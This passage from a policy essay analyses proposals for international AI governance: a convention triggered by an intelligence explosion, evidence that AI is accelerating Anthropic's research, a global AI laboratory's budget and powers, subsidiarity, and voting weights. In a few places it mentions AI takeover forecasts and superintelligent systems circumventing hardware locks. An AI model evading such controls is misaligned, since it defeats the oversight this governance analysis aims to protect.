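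The plan may also add little. If leaders see the explosion coming, they will probably arrange talks anyway, and if they don't, they won't pause just because a panel tells them to. MacAskill answers that advocacy can make leaders more likely to see it coming and respond well. Events in the autumn of 2026 provide a stronger defence of the plan. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. Amodei saw the acceleration and said so in public, yet it continued, so a commitment made in advance would have added something.

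MacAskill considers immediate regulation the strongest alternative to his convention. Governments could write rules for each of these issues now, without waiting for anyone to recognise the start of an explosion. He objects that they would know less than they will later, with worse AI to help them and fewer people convinced of the danger. He still hopes that the prospect of a convention would lead to more regulation beforehand.

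#### If the explosion never comes

In the only comment on MacAskill's note on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader warned that the explosion might never happen, and that people waiting for it might neglect dangers that build up as AI gradually improves. The reader also worried that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress wasn't exploding, and suspected that some governments would promise too much because they expected never to have to keep their promises.

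MacAskill partly answers the worry about neglect by noting that the convention would not replace earlier conferences on the same subjects. He gives a weaker answer to the risk of a false alarm, because when he says an unnecessary convention would do little harm, he considers only the meeting itself. The American commitment covers a single pause, and a president who had stopped a major industry for a month over a mistake would find it hard to do so again. A cautious panel would therefore be tempted to wait for certainty, and might wait too long.

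Promises that required little of governments at first could help, because governments would sign more readily if the intelligence explosion seemed remote. But governments would be most likely to break those promises on the day the panel made its declaration, when keeping them would suddenly require much more.

### Whether AI has already crossed the threshold

MacAskill didn't specify which benchmark scores should count, so late 2026 can be judged only against plausible versions of his threshold. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers tentatively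 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

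Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If computing power grows no faster than before, those discoveries must come perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Discoveries depend on both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. To double or triple that pace, a company needs four to nine times as much labour.

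Cotra's final guess is a speed-up of about ten times, which allows for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

These figures are very uncertain. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. A panel that looked at the lowest figure would have seen almost no acceleration to report. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

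Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that even complete automation of research tasks would produce an explosion. Many people expected software output to soar once AI could write nearly all of a company's code, but it rose only moderately. He expects that people will keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task, and that this will limit the pace. He also points out that productivity is easy to see, whereas real progress often becomes clear only in retrospect. This would make it harder for a panel to do its job of recognising the explosion as it begins.

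Others think there is hardly any time left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's findings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. MacAskill's trigger meets that standard in principle, because it has no fixed date. The Initiative would almost certainly take too long to recruit fifty states if superintelligence arrives in 2027.

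If the threshold is AI roughly doubling the pace of research at a leading developer, Anthropic has probably reached it. There is much less evidence that technology in general is advancing far faster than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

MacAskill, however, wants the panel to act near the beginning, before the worst dangers arrive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. A low risk now, with early warnings of a higher one, is close to the moment MacAskill describes. Late 2026 would therefore be a reasonable time to hold his convention, but the United States has never promised to call it.

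### Who could make the declaration

MacAskill leaves open who would appoint the panel. Its members would need to see what AI companies are doing in private. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still deny that progress had accelerated, and that the trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Public tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

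The companies know the most, but they have too much at stake. Just before selling shares to investors, when rapid progress was good for its valuation, Anthropic told them that it might soon meet its threshold. At another time it might prefer to deny an explosion that would require it to stop work for a month, and its rivals would suspect it whether it reported an explosion or denied one.

METR is more independent, though *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes its close ties to the industry. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A larger problem is that it depends on their permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Foreign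 governments would be unlikely to halt their own AI programmes based on one American company's evidence if they couldn't see it.

The UN's scientific panel has broader international standing, but it cannot make companies open their records. Some of the people who wrote the September white paper work inside the leading labs, which gives them both knowledge and a conflict of interest.

A panel appointed jointly by Washington and Beijing would be more likely to be believed in both capitals. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)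 points out that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. The dialogue could name the panel and settle its criteria before anyone knew which country a declaration would hurt more. Both governments would also have to give the panel's members a legal right to inspect unreleased models. The white paper's proposals for mandatory incident reports and independent evaluators would be a start.

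The panel's job would be easier if the trigger were directly observable. Narayanan suggests regulating the point at which AI development becomes a closed loop, with no human involvement. Inspectors could check whether people still choose the experiments and approve each new model, without estimating the speed of progress. But people might already be losing control by the time the loop closed, and MacAskill wants the delegates to meet before that. A panel could instead act when people still approved each model but no longer chose most of the experiments. This threshold would be less definite, and the companies would dispute it, but it would leave time for a convention.

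## Setting the mandate and limiting the new body's powers

Governments will want to know what an assembly will be allowed to decide before they send anyone to it. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative therefore proposes that states agree on the new organisation's scope, functions and approximate budget before they choose delegates. Each government would then know roughly how much power and money it was risking, and citizens electing a delegate would know what the job was. Limits are also easier to agree on before anyone can tell which coalition will control the votes.

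The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's draft mandate would divide the work among the safety agency, the shared laboratory and the IT Security Agency, and have the organisation set global standards for safety and privacy.

The AI Safety Agency's bans would cover research as well as development, training and deployment, and the agency would work with the intelligence services of members and non-members. It would also write and update its own definitions of what is hazardous. In Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, one of the proposed organisation's first tasks is to define "safe AGI" by deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) States could therefore agree to ban "dangerous AI" without knowing what the ban would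 cover.

The laboratory would rely mainly on project finance, in which lenders expect repayment from the project's own revenue. Member states and firms would support it by paying early for licences and products. It would pay dividends to states and directly to their citizens. It would aim for "mutual dependency" with the AI superpowers rather than try to make everything it needed, so that neither side could cut off the other without harming itself.

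The IT Security Agency would certify "critical societal infrastructure, such as social media", as well as the systems used for inspections and diplomacy. The mandate would also require that nearly all citizens of participating states learn to read and get internet access within a set time. By the Initiative's count, more than three billion people lack one or the other. Teaching and connecting them would be among the largest development programmes ever attempted, and the draft's $15 billion is only for the laboratory.

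### Whether $15 billion would buy a leading laboratory

The Initiative wants its laboratory to lead the world in safe AI, or at least share the lead. The cost depends mostly on computing power, which analysts often measure in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so $15 billion would buy roughly 480,000 of them. The table compares that number with the estimates of OpenAI's computing power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

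| | H100s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 386,000 |
| What $15 billion would buy at 2025 prices | 480,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |

Guerreschi's budget for the laboratory was generous when he first estimated it in late 2023, but two years later it would have bought little more than a quarter of one company's computing power. Newer chips give more computing power for the money, but the calculation also leaves out the cost of buildings, electricity and staff. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and at that rate it would spend the laboratory's whole budget in under four months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing at $895.4 billion, which is about sixty times the laboratory's budget.

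The campaign later mentioned several hundred billion dollars, which is closer to what a leading laboratory would need. Governments could afford this. If the members produced half of the world's output, as the Initiative's threshold requires, a contribution of 0.1% of GDP would raise about $58 billion a year. The members would probably have to pay most of the cost themselves, because private lenders would hesitate to finance a laboratory when another agency of the same organisation could ban its product. Hardware might be easier to find, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading American labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of theirs.

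The mandate should not specify a fixed sum in any case. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly tripled in a year, and a charter could easily take longer than that to ratify. States could instead agree on a share of GDP with a ceiling. They could also stop aiming to lead the field, since $15 billion would pay for a great deal of safety research and for access to computing in poorer countries. A more modest laboratory would give states less reason to accept the bans, but it would also be less dangerous in the wrong hands.

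### How much to put on one agenda

MacAskill's convention would have a much longer agenda. His Forethought note lists AI, weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings (AI systems that might be sentient), and advanced tools for persuasion and surveillance. It also includes subjects few diplomats have considered, such as who may take deuterium from the oceans for fusion power, and how people would keep any economic power once machines did all the work.

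MacAskill wants to discuss these issues together because explosive progress would push many of them onto the political agenda at about the same time. They would also affect one another. He suggests, for instance, that governments might slow AI by restricting energy use, but such a limit would achieve little if another treaty let companies build vast solar arrays in space. Rights for digital beings could distort voting in an organisation that gave states votes by population, because a state could copy its digital citizens by the million. Rapid research may also raise problems that nobody has thought of yet, and he wants a catch-all procedure for these.

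His own examples mostly support separate treaties. To answer the charge that the League of Nations and the UN have been toothless, he points out that more specific agreements did much better, and names the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Marrakesh Agreement, which founded the World Trade Organization. Of these, only the Marrakesh Agreement was a bundle. It covered goods, services and intellectual property, and states had to accept almost the whole package, so a government could concede in one field in return for a gain in another. Negotiations lasted from 1986 to 1994.

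The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows the risk of combining many issues in one treaty. Negotiators spent nine years on a single text that covered navigation, fishing and mining on the deep seabed. The United States liked most of it but refused to sign in 1982 because of the mining rules, and it has never joined, although other states largely rewrote those rules in 1994. Similarly, if a charter on AI also covered resources in space, a government that accepted inspections of AI training might still refuse to join because of a clause on asteroids.

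MacAskill's plan partly avoids this problem, because his convention would write a series of treaties and a state could presumably accept some and refuse others. But the more freely states can choose among treaties, the harder it is to trade a concession in one for a gain in another. A government that made concessions on weapons in exchange for a share of space resources would want both treaties to take effect together.

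Scher and colleagues' draft deals only with AI, yet they expect its parts to end up in different agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons. For a constituent assembly, the best compromise is probably a charter limited to frontier AI, with a clause that lets members open talks on related subjects later. Each state could then join or decline the resulting protocols. That would preserve MacAskill's catch-all procedure without delaying the first agreement until states reach the hardest one.

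### Delegates who exceed their mandate

Delegates may ignore the limits their governments set, as those at Philadelphia did in 1787. Delegates to an AI assembly would be under some pressure to do the same, because after weeks of hearing about catastrophic risks they might decide, perhaps rightly, that the agreed powers were too weak.

Governments could give their delegates binding instructions. Delaware tried this in 1787, when it forbade its delegates to give up the rule of one vote per state, but they signed a constitution that gave larger states more seats in the House of Representatives. Instructions also defeat much of the purpose of an assembly, because delegates who must ask their capitals before changing their minds are taking part in an ordinary diplomatic conference. Under the Initiative's proposal, some delegates would be elected by citizens or chosen at random, and they would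 have no government to instruct them.

A list of excluded subjects would leave delegates more freedom. States might exclude national armed forces, taxation and political speech, for example, and let the assembly decide everything else within its field. Such a list is easier to apply than a general mandate, because a clause on taxation is usually easy to recognise, whereas almost anything could count as AI safety. Someone still has to settle doubtful cases, and if the assembly does so by vote, a majority that wants to exceed the mandate can vote that its proposal falls within it.

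In 1993 the parties negotiating the end of apartheid in South Africa agreed on 34 principles that any final constitution had to respect, and they assigned a new Constitutional Court to check the text against them. An elected assembly then wrote the constitution. In September 1996 the court refused to certify it, the assembly corrected the faults, and the court approved the new version in December. States planning an AI assembly have no such court, but they could appoint a panel of judges before the delegates met and agree not to ratify anything the panel rejected.

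Ratification is the final check, but a government normally has to accept or refuse the whole text, including any clause it never authorised. Refusing may also have serious consequences. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states outside the agreement would lose access to large numbers of AI chips. If such a state appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort. A state facing those consequences is hardly free to refuse. Ratification therefore protects governments least when the charter is strictest, which is when excluded subjects and independent judges would be most useful.

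### What subsidiarity would leave to states

The Initiative also promises that the finished organisation would take only powers that "cannot be reliably left to states", communities or individuals, which is the campaign's version of subsidiarity.

European Union law has a more exact test, in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which is part of the treaty's *Title I Common Provisions*. It applies wherever the Union does not have exclusive competence, meaning the sole right to make law. In those areas the Union may act only if two conditions hold:

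- The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally.
- The Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action.

Even then, the Union may act only "in so far as" both are true. Under Article 5, the Union also has only the powers the treaties give it, and its measures must not go further than their purpose requires.

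The Initiative's wording contains only the first condition. Under it, a power that states handle badly would move to the global organisation even if that organisation would do no better. The European test doesn't apply to exclusive powers, so an assembly that gave the new organisation exclusive competence over frontier AI would exempt the powers that worry people most from the test.

#### Licensing the largest training runs

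This power passes the test easily, because no state can protect itself from a dangerous system built elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A global licensing body could apply the same limit everywhere.

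The words "in so far as" would confine the body to large training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans new runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower limit, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

These limits would have to change, however. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²⁴/3ⁿ after *n* years, and the figure would fall below 10²² after a little more than four years. Developers could then match an initially banned system without approval, unless the organisation lowered its limits. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms to slow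 the decline, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Whether the organisation lowered its limits or restricted research, its initially narrow powers might extend to people whom nobody meant to regulate.

#### Medical AI

Most rules for medical AI don't need to be part of the new body's mandate. If diagnostic software misses tumours, the harm falls mainly on patients in the countries that use it, and those countries' regulators can withdraw the product. Regulators benefit from sharing test results, but they can do that voluntarily.

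A very large training run might produce a system with dangerous general abilities, even when its purpose is medical. Scher and colleagues would therefore let an international body grant medical technology exceptions to the usual limit. That body would judge whether the training was safe, and national regulators would still judge whether the product was good medicine.

#### What chatbots may say

States disagree deeply about blasphemy, hate speech and criticism of the government, and each can regulate the services that companies offer to its residents. Most rules about what chatbots may say therefore belong with states. The exception is help with weapons whose effects cross borders. A chatbot that teaches one user to make a contagious pathogen endangers people everywhere, so a ban on such help belongs with the new body. The charter would have to define the exception narrowly, or governments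 would try to stretch it to cover dissent.

By the same test, the Initiative's draft goes too far. It would have a global organisation set privacy standards and certify social media, which seems unnecessary when states can do both.

#### Who would enforce the principle

The European Union shows that the principle of subsidiarity has little effect when nobody enforces it firmly. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law breaches the principle. If the objections represent a third of their votes, the institution that drafted the law must review it but may keep it unchanged. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, parliaments have forced such a review three times. The European Commission withdrew the first proposal, on the right to strike, in 2012, but denied that it breached the principle. It kept the other two, on a European prosecutor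 and on workers posted abroad. A stronger procedure, which requires objections from a majority and lets the Union's legislators stop a proposal, has never been used.

The EU's Court of Justice has done no more to enforce subsidiarity. The European Parliament cites a 2021 working paper which found that the court had never struck down a measure for breaching the principle. The court gives the EU institutions wide discretion and mainly checks that they had reasonable grounds and explained them. A European Parliament resolution (2025) reports only two cases that arose from the national parliaments' warning system, and the court found no violation in either.

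This record may be better than it looks, since officials who expect objections may draft more carefully. But the EU has a strong court and elected parliaments with staff to read its proposals, and a new AI organisation might have neither. The 2021 paper suggested a special chamber of presidents of national constitutional courts. A similar chamber would suit an AI organisation, particularly if the judges could block a new power before the organisation used it. In an emergency, the organisation could act first, but it would lose the power after a few weeks unless the judges approved it.

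### An unaccountable world authority

An organisation that can both ban frontier AI and build it might become a world government that nobody could remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Whoever builds AGI first must decide whom it ultimately obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the board would control a system far ahead of any other. The board might use it to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. The board could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

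MacAskill and Hadshar don't predict this outcome. It depends on an explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project, and they say nobody yet knows whether it would be. They also think that having several governments in the project would let the others resist if one became authoritarian, but would give outsiders less leverage, because a coalition would have more military power than one country and might control the whole supply chain for chips.

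The Initiative's plan would add to the danger. In the Forethought scenario, a project gets ahead by outcompeting its rivals, whereas the Initiative would outlaw many of them. Every time the safety agency judged a competing system too dangerous, the laboratory in the same organisation would benefit. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also says that the organisation might take exclusive control of the most capable systems and become a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the world's highest-level decisions. The Initiative hopes the singleton would be democratic and federal. Guerreschi now lists "authoritarian capture" as one of the futures that a proper treaty would avert, but an organisation with these powers would be an obvious target for anyone attempting it.

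MacAskill and Hadshar would reduce the risk by giving control to a coalition of democracies. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international project. This is some evidence that a global majority could vote for an undemocratic organisation, but people who would accept a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one ruling the world. Leaving out authoritarian states would also give some well-armed governments a reason to steal the models or attack. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, but it is hard to see how a project that could disarm those countries could make such assurances credible.

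#### The risk of having no treaty

An organisation that bans frontier AI without building any is less dangerous, but it still needs intrusive powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". The treaty would gather AI chips in monitored facilities and let officials interview researchers, track where they work and sit inside high-risk companies as auditors. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, which could leave between one and ten people in control of it.

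MacAskill and Hadshar share that fear. They think a company's AGI would probably answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders, unless a government took it over first. Critics of a world authority therefore can't assume that power would stay widely spread without one.

But the forecast depends on one developer pulling far ahead. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 give five leading American developers computing power equivalent to between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100 chips each, and it was unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had the most. If they stay that close, the alternative to a treaty is several rival companies under one government, which would be less concentrated than a single global laboratory. A ban that worked would not concentrate power in this way, because nobody would have superintelligence. The reply by Scher and colleagues therefore defends their own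 draft well but is a poor defence of the Initiative's combined organisation.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

Dividing the work between agencies helps only if they are independent. The Initiative puts all three under one governance structure, so the same majority could direct both the agency that imposes bans and the laboratory that builds AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974 after critics complained that it was too lenient. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends separating roles within a single project, with specialised auditors, a risk-estimation team separate from the people managing the risks, and a plan for responding to internal power grabs.

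Two organisations with separate charters, budgets and boards would be safer. States could still link them by opening the laboratory only to those that had ratified the ban. Access would reward compliance, but the laboratory would benefit less directly from the regulator's decisions.

Courts need the same independence. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, disputes go to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and the council acts only by consensus. If one of them bombed a data centre in another country and called it a protective action, the council could condemn the strike only if that government agreed. The two powers may not join on other terms, but this arrangement leaves every other country without a court. An AI organisation with wider membership could let outside judges hear such cases, although a powerful member might still ignore their rulings.

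An agreement can be too easy or too hard to amend. In the same draft, the council can amend the agreement by consensus, while other parties can only make recommendations, so two governments could rewrite the duties of every other member. Requiring a supermajority of all members would prevent this, but it would also make it hard to take back a power that the organisation had misused. The charter could set a high threshold for adding powers and a lower one for removing them. The lower threshold would not apply to the core ban, which a few defectors should not be able to dissolve.

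Scher and colleagues would hold a review conference every three years and admit that AI may change too fast even for that. The Initiative wants periodic constitutional conventions. However, a review changes nothing if the members fail to agree. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a governing arrangement that is openly temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years. Their precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the early satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements in 1964 and received permanent ones in 1973. Another part of the Forethought series calls Intelsat proof that states can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. An expiry date would suit the laboratory, whose managers would have to win approval again, but it would be risky for the ban, because developers could start training the day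 the ban lapsed.

The right to leave creates a similar dilemma. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. This right does little to protect a state from a council that abuses its powers. Yet a ban that states could leave freely would fail as soon as a leading developer's government left, and North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that sanctions may not be enough to stop a determined state. The rules could reasonably make the ban hard to leave while letting members quit the laboratory easily and recover part of their investment.

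All these safeguards assume that the organisation obeys its charter. A laboratory with superintelligence might be able to ignore it, so members would need some physical control over the laboratory before it became that powerful. Scher and colleagues describe AI chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing a licence. They suggest this to discourage withdrawal, but members could also use it against the organisation itself. If a third of members could shut down the laboratory's chips, they would not have to rely on a court. Reliable locks of this kind don't exist yet, and a superintelligent system might find a way around them. Until engineers have built locks that work, states have good reason to keep the power to build frontier AI out of the charter.

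## Dividing seats and counting votes

Governments would bargain hard over seats, because whoever controls the assembly's votes would decide how independent the new body's judges are and how easily its members can amend the charter.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposed an assembly in which citizens of the participating states would directly elect 20% of the delegates and organisers would choose another 5% by random sample. Governments would presumably appoint the remaining 75%. Each state's votes would depend mainly on its population and gross domestic product (GDP). States that joined early would get extra votes for a time, as would the superpowers, but the Initiative would suspend either superpower until the other joined.

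The Initiative gives no formula, so a government reading the plan can't tell how much GDP counts compared with population or how large the extra votes are. It also can't tell whether a quarter of the delegates would hold a quarter of the votes, or how many elected seats each country would fill.

GDP's weight is meant to fall to zero as participating states meet the mandate's targets for literacy and internet access. This timing makes little sense for the assembly itself, which would sit for weeks and then dissolve. Meeting the targets would take many years, so GDP would still count in full when delegates voted on the charter. The reduction could only affect later bodies, such as the organisation's governing council or a convention that revised the charter.

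*Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026), a set of guidelines for transnational citizens' assemblies, explains that delegates chosen by lot are supposed to mirror the population in age, gender, education and geography. If they held five per cent of the seats in a 400-member assembly, there would be only 20 of them. Drawn in proportion to population, three or four each would come from India and China, probably one from the United States and none from most countries. Twenty people can't mirror the world's population, but they could still be useful because they wouldn't take instructions from a government or need to please voters.

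The citizens' delegates also raise a legal problem. Under Articles 7 and 8 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a person who adopts a treaty text on behalf of a state normally needs authority from that state, and an unauthorised act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Elected delegates would represent voters, while those chosen by lot would have no particular constituency. States could agree in advance to count the delegates' votes anyway. Governments could instead formally adopt the text the assembly had approved, but this would give them a chance to reopen it.

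### Consensus, majority and supermajority

Delegates adopt a text by consensus, without a vote, when nobody formally objects. A delegation that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent. Under a simple majority, a text needs more than half of the votes. A supermajority rule usually requires two thirds or three quarters, so a minority can block a text with more than one third or one quarter of the votes, respectively.

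Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review of the research, explains that a higher threshold makes decisions slower but leaves fewer states at risk of losing a vote on something they care about. States tend to comply well with rules adopted unanimously, since every state has accepted them. But people who work at international organisations told researchers that consensus rules made those organisations worse at solving problems. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, which gives states different numbers of votes.

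Under Article 9(2) of the Vienna Convention, a conference can replace the default two-thirds rule only if two thirds of the states present and voting agree. Each state has one vote in that decision, even if the proposal is to give some states more votes than others. If 60 states attended and all voted, 21 small ones could block weighted voting. The Initiative would avoid this dispute by settling the rules before the assembly meets, but small states opposed to weighted voting could then refuse to take part.

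Delegates can also try for consensus and vote only if they can't reach it. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends this for a council of 40 states that would approve the panel's annual report. Experts would write the report, and the council could change their wording only by a two-thirds vote. A state that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote.

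That arrangement suits a scientific report better than a charter. If amendments needed a two-thirds majority, just over a third of the votes could keep any clause in the first draft, which would give whoever wrote the draft a large advantage. A better rule would let a simple majority change individual clauses but require a supermajority to adopt the whole text. The Initiative proposes that delegates work from a single text under "majority and supermajority rule", but does not specify which decisions need a supermajority.

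### The Arms Trade Treaty

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, turned to a vote after consensus failed. On 28 March 2013, at the end of a two-week UN conference, its president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled there was no consensus because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Five days later, supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'* (2013) records 154 votes in favour, 3 against and 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against it.

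This is the best precedent for the campaign's claim that voting can save a treaty that a few determined opponents are blocking. But delegates had negotiated the text under a consensus rule, so it already contained the compromises needed for consensus. Liechtenstein's representative thought the final version was much stronger than the one delegates would have adopted in July 2012, when an earlier conference had also failed. The extra months of negotiation may have helped strengthen the text, and the vote came only at the end.

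Some governments resented the push to adopt the treaty by vote. Cuba complained that other countries had agreed to "force" a decision, and Nicaragua warned that a vote would waste a chance to make the treaty universal.

The abstentions also make the victory look less complete. The treaty won 98% of the votes cast, but the General Assembly's rules don't count abstentions as votes. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Egypt abstained, and by the figures in Worldometer's *Most populous countries* they now have 41% of the world's people. If votes had been weighted by population and the treaty had needed two thirds of all possible votes, it would have failed.

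The vote also did not reliably predict which states would join. China abstained but became a party in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but never ratified the treaty and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

### A worked example

Since the Initiative has no published formula, any calculation needs an invented one. A simple illustration is to give each state the average of its shares of world population and world GDP:

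weight = (population share + GDP share) ÷ 2

The population shares come from Worldometer's figures for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, puts American GDP at $32.64 trillion and Chinese GDP at $21.55 trillion. India's is $4.06 trillion, according to 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same forecasts. The European Union's figures are rounder estimates, based on about 450 million people and a GDP of about $22.5 trillion across its 27 members.

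For the United States, the calculation is (4.2 + 25.5) ÷ 2, or 14.9% of the votes. The fourth column of the table shows the result if elected and randomly chosen delegates hold a quarter of all votes and governments hold the other three quarters.

| | Population share | GDP share | Illustrative weight | Weight if governments hold 75% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 25.5% | 14.9% | 11.1% |
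| China | 17.0% | 16.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| India | 17.8% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| European Union | 5.4% | 17.6% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| United States and China together | 21.2% | 42.3% | 31.8% | 23.8% |

To block a charter, the United States and China together would need more than a third of the votes under a two-thirds rule and more than a quarter under a three-quarters rule.

| Who holds the votes | American and Chinese share | Can they block at two thirds? | Can they block at three quarters? |
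|---|---|---|---|
| Governments hold all votes | 31.8% | No, by 1.6 points | Yes |
| Governments hold 75% | 23.8% | No | No, by 1.2 points |
| Governments hold all votes, weighted by population only | 21.2% | No | No |
| One state, one vote | 1.0% | No | No |

The choice between two thirds and three quarters affects more than the two superpowers. At three quarters, any two of the United States, China, India and the EU could together block a charter, except India and the EU. This would give a joint veto to the United States and the EU, for example, and another to China and India. No pair could block a charter at two thirds.

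#### How fragile the results are

The United States and China together fall just short of being able to block a two-thirds vote. They could block one if Japan or Indonesia joined them, or if they received a bonus of about 8% on their own votes. The Initiative has promised superpowers a "significant" voting advantage.

Attendance matters even more, and the table assumes that every state attends and votes. If India abstained and the rule counted only votes cast, the combined American and Chinese share would rise from 31.8% to 35.5%. The Initiative would be willing to convene the assembly once its members had half of the world's population and GDP. If the members had exactly half and included the United States and China, those two countries would hold 64% of the votes. They could block anything, and would be a few points short of passing a charter by themselves under a two-thirds rule.

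The distribution of votes also depends on how economists measure GDP. Market exchange rates make poorer countries' economies look smaller than they do at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for their lower prices. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, put world output for the year at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. American output is the same under both measures, so using purchasing power parity would reduce the United States' share of the votes from about 15% to about 9%. The United States and China together would have about 28%, still enough to block a decision that requires three quarters of the votes. The IMF uses a blend of the two measures to calculate its members' quotas, with 60% of the weight on market rates.

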